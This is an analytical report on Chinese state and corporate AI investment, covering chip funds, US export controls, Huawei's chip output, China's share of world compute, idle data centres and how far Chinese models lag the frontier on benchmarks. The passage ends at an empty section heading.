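The clearest state-led attempt at a frontier model predates the present boom. In 2018 the science ministry and the Beijing city government backed the creation of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory. In June 2021 BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Some foreign commentators took the difference as a sign that China had moved ahead.

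The comparison was misleading because Wu Dao 2.0 used only part of its parameters for any given word, a design known as mixture of experts. Its size was therefore a poor guide to how much computation went into it or how capable it was. Wu Dao has since lost its prominence. By 2025 RAND listed it as the public-sector example among China's foundation models (large general-purpose models), but the Chinese developers that now compete near the frontier are companies.

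The people who worked on Wu Dao did better than its models. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the project, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who had worked on it, later founded Moonshot. Their careers fit RAND's view that state support for research and talent helps, but do not prove it, because both were accomplished researchers who could have trained large models elsewhere. Still, the public laboratory gave them early practice with very large models, which probably made it more valuable than Wu Dao alone would suggest.

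Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory in 2019. Its early backers included large private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Local governments began investing heavily in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek became famous. Within weeks, state investors from Hangzhou put in more than 1 billion yuan, Zhuhai's Huafa Group 500 million, and investors from Chengdu 300 million. Zhipu lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of that year. If that loss roughly matches its cash needs, the cities' 1.8 billion yuan covered four or five months. In July 2026, Zhipu offered shares worth about 16 times what the cities had invested.

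City money may therefore have helped Zhipu reach its stock-market listing, but it can't have funded most of the company's spending since. Zhipu is still among the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, though it has lost its high valuation.

State money can also have drawbacks for the company that receives it. Wang reports that local officials commonly want companies to bring capital back into the local economy, and that companies do so by moving resources from long-term work to tangible short-term projects. For a model developer, that could mean having engineers install systems for city agencies rather than work on the next model.

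### Chips

Chips are the best test of what sustained central funding can do, because Beijing has funded the industry for twelve years. The Big Fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The third round is slightly larger than the first two together, and Wang notes that it alone roughly matches the $52.7 billion American CHIPS Act. Fortune (2024) reported that the third round's money comes from the central government and state-owned banks and enterprises.

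China's chip production has fallen far short of official targets. Under the industrial plan Made in China 2025, Beijing wanted domestic production to meet 40 percent of the country's chip needs by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. IC Insights, a market research firm, estimated that factories in China made about 16 percent by value of the chips the country bought in 2020. Foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix owned many of those factories, and Chinese-owned companies supplied only about 6 percent.

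The share has very likely risen since then, because Chinese chipmakers have expanded greatly and American controls have given their customers a strong reason to buy at home. But a country can make most of its cheap chips for cars and appliances and still lack the advanced ones that matter most for AI. Its share will then look much higher by number of chips than by value.

The record of individual companies is stronger. According to Wang, the first round of the Big Fund supported SMIC, which manufactures chips that other companies design; YMTC, which makes memory chips; and the equipment makers NAURA and Piotech. It also supported the manufacturer Hua Hong and many smaller suppliers of packaging and materials, according to All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*.

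The Big Fund contributed more to the success of some of these companies than others. SMIC had been in business for 14 years when the fund began, though advanced factories are so expensive that it could hardly have expanded as fast without state capital. YMTC is the closest known example of a strong company that would not exist without state money. The Big Fund, Hubei province and the state-linked Tsinghua Unigroup set it up in 2016, when China had no significant producer of its kind of memory and private investors were unlikely to finance a new entrant against Samsung on that scale. Within about six years, YMTC was selling chips close to those of the world's leading makers.

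The failures were expensive too. Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC) announced a 128 billion yuan plan in 2017 to make advanced chips. Its private founders had no record in the industry, and a district government supplied much of the early money. It ran out of cash in 2020 and closed without selling a chip. The loss was limited because the company had invested only about 15 billion yuan by the end of 2019, some 12 percent of the announced sum.

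Tsinghua Unigroup bought chip companies with borrowed money until it defaulted on a bond in November 2020. It went through a court-supervised restructuring, and new owners took over in 2022. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. Unigroup also co-founded YMTC, so the same spending contributed to both Unigroup's failure and YMTC's success.

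In July 2022, corruption investigators targeted senior managers of the Big Fund itself, including its head, Ding Wenwu. Beijing responded by directing the fund's third round more closely. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* lists fraud and corruption under the earlier model among the reasons for this change, along with American sanctions. Closer supervision may reduce theft, but it could also make officials more cautious, and fear of blame already slows the local funds.

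The fund has begun to recover some of its money. Wei (2025), in *China's Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms*, reported that in November 2025 its first phase planned to sell stakes in Piotech and Yandong Microelectronics worth more than 3 billion yuan, about 2 percent of the first round. More sales followed in early 2026, including shares in Anlogic, according to Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026). The sales show that some stakes found buyers, but outsiders cannot calculate the fund's return without a full account of its purchases, write-offs and sales. Guidance funds in general have earned little. Kajitani and colleagues cite data from March 2018 showing that government-led industrial funds earned an average return on exit less than a third of that earned by private-equity funds.

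In twelve years, the Big Fund has produced several real companies, but it has also produced a lot of waste and fallen far short of its targets. An investor would call that a disappointment, but a government that expected to lose access to foreign chips might reasonably think it worth the money, because even an expensive domestic supplier is valuable when there is no other.

### Solar panels and electric vehicles

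Chinese industrial policy has produced better results in solar panels and electric vehicles, the examples its supporters prefer to talk about. By 2022 China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every main stage of solar-panel manufacturing, according to the International Energy Agency. China had invested over $50 billion in new capacity since 2011, ten times as much as Europe. The $50 billion is total investment, not the cost to the state, which also included cheap land, local loans and support for buyers. Panel prices fell by roughly 90 percent in the 2010s.

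Investors did much worse than buyers. The main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt in 2013, and other manufacturers have lost heavily in each period of overcapacity since.

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated that government support for electric vehicles totaled about $231 billion from 2009 to 2023, more than twice the combined total of the Big Fund's three rounds. Support per vehicle fell by about two-thirds between 2018 and 2023, so the industry was becoming less dependent on it. Wang reports that BYD sold roughly 38 percent more battery-electric vehicles than Tesla in 2025.

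The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that industrial policy in China typically creates far more losers than winners, at great cost, and that this may be true even of electric cars. The cost is a stronger objection than the number of losers. A large market share does not guarantee a good return. Branstetter and colleagues describe research which found that shipbuilding subsidies greatly increased China's output and share of the world market but brought little long-term profit or innovation, and cost more than they were worth.

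Most of Kennedy's total consists of tax exemptions and rebates for people who bought electric cars. The state also used guidance funds, as when Hefei rescued the carmaker NIO with a 7 billion yuan investment in 2020, but its main policy was to increase demand and let carmakers compete for it. The success of electric cars is therefore better evidence for subsidising demand than for announcing investment funds. Beijing also subsidises demand in AI, through vouchers that help firms pay for computing power, but the headline sums are mostly for investment funds.

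### How far AI resembles solar and cars

Solar panels became cheap mainly because manufacturers made so many of them. As a rule of thumb, each doubling of the total number produced cuts the price by about 20 percent. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, the price is about 11 percent of where it began. Subsidised overproduction speeds this up, so even panels sold at a loss lower the industry's costs.

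A language model has a different cost structure. The average cost of an answer is the training cost divided by the number of answers, plus the cost of computing each one. Volume makes an existing model cheaper to offer, because it spreads the training cost over more answers and developers learn to run models more efficiently. But the next frontier model is still expensive to train, because it usually takes a larger training run than the last. A hundred companies that each train a similar model mostly repeat each other's work instead of building on it. Some of what they learn spreads through published methods and engineers who change jobs, which makes the duplication less wasteful.

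The largest difference is access to equipment. Chinese panel makers needed only capital to enter the business, because they could buy their first production lines from Western suppliers. Export controls limit the equipment that Chinese AI developers and chipmakers can buy, so they need more than capital.

Even with state funding, replacing the software that works with foreign chips is also slow. RAND reports that Beijing is funding Denglin Technology and Moore Threads to develop alternatives to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programming depends on, but that Chinese alternatives were still too immature in 2025 to replace it fully. At that time, developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei's hardware. Alibaba's decision to train its next Qwen on its own chips suggests that this is changing, but AI companies in 2026 still have to solve this software problem, which solar companies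 never had.

AI more closely resembles electric cars in home demand. Chinese customers processed 536.7 trillion tokens through the country's public clouds in the first half of 2025, according to Wang, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. That is a faster start than electric cars had. Solar companies sold most of their early output to subsidised buyers in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, so they did not need a large home market at first. The weakness in AI demand is that most chatbot users pay nothing, whereas subsidised car buyers still paid most of the price of a car.

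The precedent fits some parts of AI better than others. Humanoid robots use motors, batteries and sensors that get cheaper with volume, and China already has the factories. The robot maker Unitree, founded in 2016, stayed relatively obscure for years. After the industry ministry issued guidelines in 2023, Unitree raised nearly 1 billion yuan from a group that included Shenzhen's state venture firm and the China Internet Investment Fund. Within two years, China had more than 150 humanoid robot manufacturers. A shake-out followed by cheap exports would be normal for that industry. Cheap AI models that are good enough for everyday work could develop similarly.

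The chip industry is the better precedent for frontier models. Both depend on equipment that foreign governments can withhold, and the most advanced chips remain hard to make even for a country that produces many cheaper ones. If the comparison holds, another large state fund will probably create some capable suppliers over about a decade, at high cost and well behind the official schedule.

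## How much computing power the money can buy

Tencent's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was about six times what it had been a year earlier, but its computing power didn't necessarily grow sixfold. Part of any budget goes on buildings, power supply and networks. How much compute the rest buys depends on which chips are available and what they cost.

Huawei raised the guide price of the Ascend 950DT, its most advanced AI chip, by about 60 percent in three months, to roughly 250,000 yuan, according to the German market report *Huawei-Aktie* (2026). At that price, 600 million yuan buys about 2,400 chips, compared with about 3,800 before the increase.

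Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match their peak speed. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses peak speed at 8-bit precision. At that precision, the 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The 600 million yuan therefore buys about 1,200 H100e at the new price and 1,900 at the old one.

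Capex also leaves out compute that a company rents, such as the capacity Chinese companies have used in foreign data centres.

### Export controls from 2022 to early 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. A year later it revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also barred exports of the chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Chinese companies could apparently still use chips that someone else owned abroad, and data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours expanded rapidly.

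In December 2024 the United States tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added rules for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries had been a gap in the controls. When investigators took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processor silicon from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and memory from South Korea.

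The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). In April 2025 it had halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits, but it allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

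In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the stronger H200. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security judged each application separately. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and chips that passed through the United States on the way faced a 25 percent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

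By then Beijing was also limiting supply. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that regulators had privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor. 聯合新聞網 relayed the report in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*.

### The November 2026 rule and Tencent's next model

BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough for experiments and running smaller models, but training a frontier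 model takes tens of thousands of chips.

Companies can't get around the limit by splitting work between sites, because linked data centres count together. They can't use a foreign subsidiary either, because the rule applies based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule also covers using the chips to train models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It exempts commercial recommender systems, which should help ByteDance run TikTok's feed but not train its language models.

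Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so much of the effect will come after mid-February 2027. It is uncertain how strictly BIS will apply the rule. BIS claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations, and notes that BIS had backed a bill that would let it regulate remote access.

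Tencent expects its next Hunyuan model to take longer because of the rule, and Martin Lau said the rule set back everyone in China. HK01 reported that the company argued Chinese firms now had less access to advanced compute, regardless of when they had started renting or building abroad. Tencent had reportedly rented 100,000 chips from the American cloud company Oracle, but Oracle dropped the deal in November, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*.

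In August 2025, Tencent said it already owned enough chips to train models for several years. It may have underestimated its needs, or it may have wanted to reassure investors during an earlier shortage. Tencent has enough of some kinds of compute. Its chief executive, Pony Ma, said the cloud business grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 partly because Tencent set aside more chips to rent out, The Business Times reported. That business mostly runs finished models, and Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, said the company's more efficient models needed a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, according to The Straits Times. The delay therefore seems to come from a shortage of chips that are good for training.

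### What Chinese factories can make

Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch based its estimate on the supply of memory for each chip. The Wall Street Journal's sources gave the same figure for 2026.

| Huawei chip | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, with lower bandwidth than HBM |
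| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips equal about 880,000 H100e. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. The share reaches 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's ranges.

Half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, designed to process users' requests rather than for training. Another third of the chips need foreign memory. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory this year, so Huawei can't repeat its 2026 output in 2027 unless Chinese memory makers expand quickly or smugglers bring in more. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's computing output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

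Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is the other limit. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, and in the simplest model the working share falls exponentially with area. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of pieces the size of those in the 910C (665 square millimetres) would work. Huawei cut the size to about 400 square millimetres in the 950, probably because it now relies more on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. At the same defect rate, 45 percent of these smaller pieces would work. They also do less computing. Epoch's totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, and a 950 to about 0.5.

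Chinese manufacturers want to raise output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to the Journal's report. Memory production should grow too. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia will also get more computing power out of each gigabyte, so the gap in total computing power will close more slowly than the gap in memory.

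Other Chinese companies add a good deal to Huawei's output, though estimates of how much are poor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports 1.65 million AI chips from all Chinese makers, apparently in 2025. If that figure is comparable with Epoch's 800,000 for Huawei, the other companies made about half of the chips. Their share of the computing power could be much smaller, because the count doesn't adjust for how powerful each chip is.

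Some analysts are more pessimistic than Epoch about Huawei's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch's figure for 2026 would be almost four times Nvidia's output that year, so the paper and Epoch must start from very different estimates of Huawei's production. Epoch's estimate is easier to check because it lists production by chip and memory source. The Journal's sources also independently support Epoch's total.

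DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng is more optimistic about the chips themselves. He told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones and that production capacity was the only problem from 2026 to 2028. Epoch estimates that they are about four years behind in performance, since the 950DT does half as much arithmetic as a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Liang may be thinking of whole systems, where Huawei does better. Both expect a chip shortage through 2028.

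### Nvidia chips inside China

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

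Buying a chip didn't guarantee that it could enter mainland China. Reuters reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. The H200 has about the same peak computing power as the H100, so that stock equals about 600,000 H100e, two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for the year. If the count is right, Beijing could relieve much of the shortage by letting the chips in.

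At $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales in the latest quarter. The reported count may be too high, or much of the stock may have come from earlier quarters. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each in recent months, so Beijing isn't keeping all of the chips out.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had also brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Trade records give this some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Mismatches like this can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, but few are this large.

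### Compute rented abroad

Rented compute is the hardest source to measure, because the chips appear in another country's statistics and another company's accounts. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a loose upper bound. It estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent, and customers everywhere were competing for them.

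Individual deals show that Chinese companies used this market heavily. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Reports in late 2025 described a plan by the Japanese company Datasection to give Tencent access to tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 a chip and Nvidia's 2026 average of about 3.9 H100e per chip, $44 billion would buy around 4.3 million H100e, almost five times Huawei's annual output. This probably overstates the number of chips, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and some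 of the affected data centres also serve other customers. But even a quarter of that would exceed Huawei's 2026 output. Foreign data centres may have been the largest source of new compute for the companies that could afford them.

Kress expects no effect on Nvidia's total revenue because other buyers are waiting. Some of the compute that Chinese companies lose will therefore probably go to their American rivals.

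### Chinese and Nvidia chips compared

Earlier in 2026, Epoch found that Nvidia's B300 offered about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same memory bandwidth per dollar, assuming a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. The table uses the higher prices reported in September and gives speeds in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second) and teraflops (trillions).

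| Chip | Approximate price | Speed at 4-bit precision | Memory bandwidth | Teraflops per dollar | Gigabytes a second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 13.5 petaflops | 8 terabytes a second | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Huawei 950DT | $37,300 | 2 petaflops | 4 terabytes a second | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Huawei 950PR | $12,000 | 2 petaflops | 1.6 terabytes a second | 0.17 | 0.13 |

At these prices, the B300 offers about six times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and almost twice as much bandwidth. The cheaper 950PR compares better, with about half the B300's arithmetic per dollar. Companies in China can't legally buy the B300, so the table shows their disadvantage against American competitors rather than their options.

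The comparison depends on what the chips are used for. When a model answers a question, it first processes the request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer piece by piece, reading its parameters from memory each time, so memory bandwidth matters more. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage, and a company can pair it with stronger chips for the second.

Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and each one sits idle while waiting for data. Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. Software is a bigger weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep training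 on Western chips when they can get them, and accept higher costs on domestic ones when they can't.

Recent evidence mostly fits that expectation. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that the developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules ban from export to China. The patterns can't show whether those chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

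The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips. Large training runs on domestic hardware therefore seem possible, but nobody has published how their cost compares with that of the same runs on Nvidia chips.

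DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. At 250,000 yuan each, 160,000 chips would cost 40 billion yuan, well over a third of DeepSeek's second funding round. That number is also half of Huawei's estimated 950DT output for 2026, though DeepSeek may receive the chips over a longer period. Until Huawei can make more, DeepSeek's purchases will leave fewer chips for Tencent, ByteDance and other buyers.

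### China's share of world compute

Four estimates of China's position are fairly consistent once their different definitions are taken into account.

| Basis of the estimate | What it measures | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, from customs records and domestic production | AI compute installed since 2022 | About 10 percent of the world total, against 72 percent for the United States |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | Compute in 2025 | 14 percent of the American total |
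| Calculation from Epoch's smuggling range | H100e in China at the end of 2025 | Roughly 8 to 14 percent of the world total |
| Epoch, from memory supply | Huawei's output in 2026 | Just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, at most 6 percent |

Epoch estimates China's share at 10 percent and the United States' at 72 percent. China's share is therefore about 14 percent of the American one, which matches Bernstein's figure. The match may be partly coincidence, since one estimate covers several years and the other covers a single year.

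The third estimate starts from Epoch's statement that its median of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be about a third of China's total. That implies roughly 2 million H100e in the country, of which about 1.3 million were imported legally or made in China. Using the low and high smuggling figures instead gives totals of 1.6 million and 2.9 million. American companies had sold about 20 million H100e of chips worldwide by then, and Chinese chips add a little to that.

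These estimates all exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the companies had rented a tenth of the 9 million H100e on the world market, that would have added 900,000 to the 2 million inside China. The November rule could therefore reduce the compute Chinese developers can use without changing China's measured share.

China's share of the world's AI computing power will probably fall, at least for a while. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei hasn't quite doubled its unit output in 2026, and Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales to China. To keep a tenth of the total, China would need much faster growth from its other chipmakers, more smuggling, or the release of the H200s in Hong Kong.

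### Whether cheaper buildings close the gap

A rough calculation can test the analyst Ke Yan's argument that lower building costs narrow the spending gap with American companies. Suppose an American company spends 35 percent of a data centre's cost on the building and power supply and 65 percent on computing equipment. If the building and power supply cost nothing in China, but the equipment provided half as much computing power per dollar, as the 950PR does, the same computing power would still cost 30 percent more there. With the 950DT, it would cost about four times as much.

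Weaker chips can also need more space and electricity for the same work, which offsets some of the saving. Even if buildings were free, Chinese-made chips would have to offer at least 65 percent as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's for the saving to make up the difference. Because buildings cost money, the actual threshold is higher.

The argument is stronger for a company that has Nvidia chips in China, because it benefits from cheap construction without having to use weaker chips. Tencent and ByteDance may have had this advantage for some of their capacity. But the November rule, the end of Nvidia's licensed sales and Beijing's import limits all push companies towards domestic chips, so a yuan may buy less compute in 2027 than it did in 2025.

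There is little direct evidence on Chinese building costs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, with 170 megawatts of power capacity and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $6.4 billion. It projects that the site will reach 351 megawatts in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. Both figures come to about $38 million a megawatt, which suggests that Epoch calculates the cost from the power capacity, so they can't be used to tell whether Huawei builds more cheaply. Even this site has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

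### The data centres that stood idle

The chip shortage and the empty data centres mostly involve different buyers. After ChatGPT's release, local governments, state-owned companies and investors with little experience of computing rushed to build AI data centres. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that they had announced more than 500 projects in the previous two years. It cited Chinese media reports that as much as 80 percent of the new capacity was unused, which is close to Wang's figure of 20 to 30 percent usage.

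Beijing encouraged data centre construction through its East Data, West Computing programme, which steers projects towards western provinces with cheap land and power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counted 633 large data centres, 60 AI computing centres and 14 national supercomputing centres in China in 2023.

Many of the new centres were unsuitable for large training runs. A hundred centres with 1,000 chips each, running at 25 percent of capacity, would have 75,000 idle chips, but no single centre could hold a run that needs 20,000 chips on one fast network. Connections between distant centres are slow, and local operators had bought chips from different makers with incompatible software. Remote sites were also poorly suited to running chatbots, because distant users waited longer for answers. Many smaller companies, which had been the expected customers, gave up training their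 own models once they could download good ones for free.

The government responded by making new data centres harder to build and trying to find buyers for existing capacity. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Beijing had begun a national review of data centres and that more than 100 projects had been cancelled in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Officials also planned a national network through which operators could sell spare computing power. Such a network can find small jobs for idle chips, but it can't turn scattered sites into a training cluster.

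The usage figures are now old, and demand has changed. By September 2026, ByteDance's demand for chips was so strong that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, doubled its deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 for the year and diverted chips meant for its own use, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). If large companies will now take weaker chips for running models, some of the idle centres may have found customers, though it would take new usage figures to show how many.

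### What the extra money has bought

In 2026 the extra money has bought more chips, but much of it has gone on higher prices. Based on Epoch's estimates of Huawei's output, the chips would cost about 187 billion yuan ($28 billion) at the prices reported in September. That is about 40 percent more than the 134 billion yuan they would have cost before the year's increases. Many contracts were signed at lower prices, so buyers won't pay the full increase this year.

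That bill is between a fifth and a quarter of what the four largest Chinese spenders may invest in 2026. Together they could evidently buy every chip Huawei makes and have most of their budgets left for other suppliers, buildings and foreign sites. If any one of them spends more, that mainly changes who gets the chips.

Higher prices haven't brought much more supply because Chinese chipmakers rely on foreign memory. The Standard's sources said that these companies buy high-bandwidth memory on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere. Buyers can get round the export controls this way, but some of the money goes to middlemen rather than into new factories. Over several years, spending on Chinese memory and chip plants should add more supply. Liang expects the capacity shortage to ease considerably after about five years.

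The output and price of Huawei's 950DT will be the best test in 2027 of whether the limit on chip supply is easing. It will be easing if Huawei delivers twice the 320,000 units estimated for 2026, mostly with Chinese memory, and the price falls back towards 156,000 yuan. If deliveries stay flat and the price keeps rising, larger budgets will mostly push up the price of the same number of chips. Customs records of H200s entering the mainland and the number of licences BIS grants under the November rule would be almost as useful, because imports could change the supply faster than any factory could.

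## Has model capability followed the spending?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every frontier model came from an American developer, according to Epoch AI. The best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In 2026 most estimates of the gap fell between four and eight months. Chinese spending rose steeply over this period, but so did American spending. A steady lag could therefore mean that the money achieved little, or that it was just enough to keep the gap from widening.

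### How evaluators measure the lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Chinese developers' lag on this index depends on the level of performance chosen. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, above OpenAI's four-month-old o1-mini (136.6) but below the one-month-old o1 (142.7). Chinese developers did not pass o1 until July. The lag was therefore one month at R1's level, four months at o1-mini's and seven at o1's. The one-month figure is especially doubtful because R1's score has a margin of error of about two points either way.

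Analysts can also convert a gap in points into months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points equals about six months. This method tends to give longer lags than comparing release dates. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of eight points, or four months by release date. At the average rate, eight points would take almost seven months. The two measures probably differ because capability rises in jumps. A new open model may match a closed one released four months earlier, then fall further behind while its developer prepares the next.

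The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, estimates model capability with a method from exam research, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is 50 percent when θ equals δ. CAISI rescales the results so that every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task.

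CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

### Why public benchmarks can flatter a model

DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of tests.

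| Test | Type | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public mathematics problems | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Public science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public programming tasks | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Unpublished programming tasks | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Unpublished reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |

A public test can overstate a model's ability because its questions, or very similar ones, end up in the training data. Developers also decide which results to publish. But the table doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the answers. Scores on the first two tests are already close to the maximum, so even a much better model could gain only a few points, and a model may be better at familiar kinds of task.

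CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip export controls, so it isn't disinterested. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it gave each of five fields equal weight.

Many AI companies, not just Chinese ones, buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of Zhipu's model. The article defends Zhipu's published scores as real but says GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading American models. A narrow model can do well on programming tests and still disappoint people who use it for other work.

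### The lag from 2023 to late 2026

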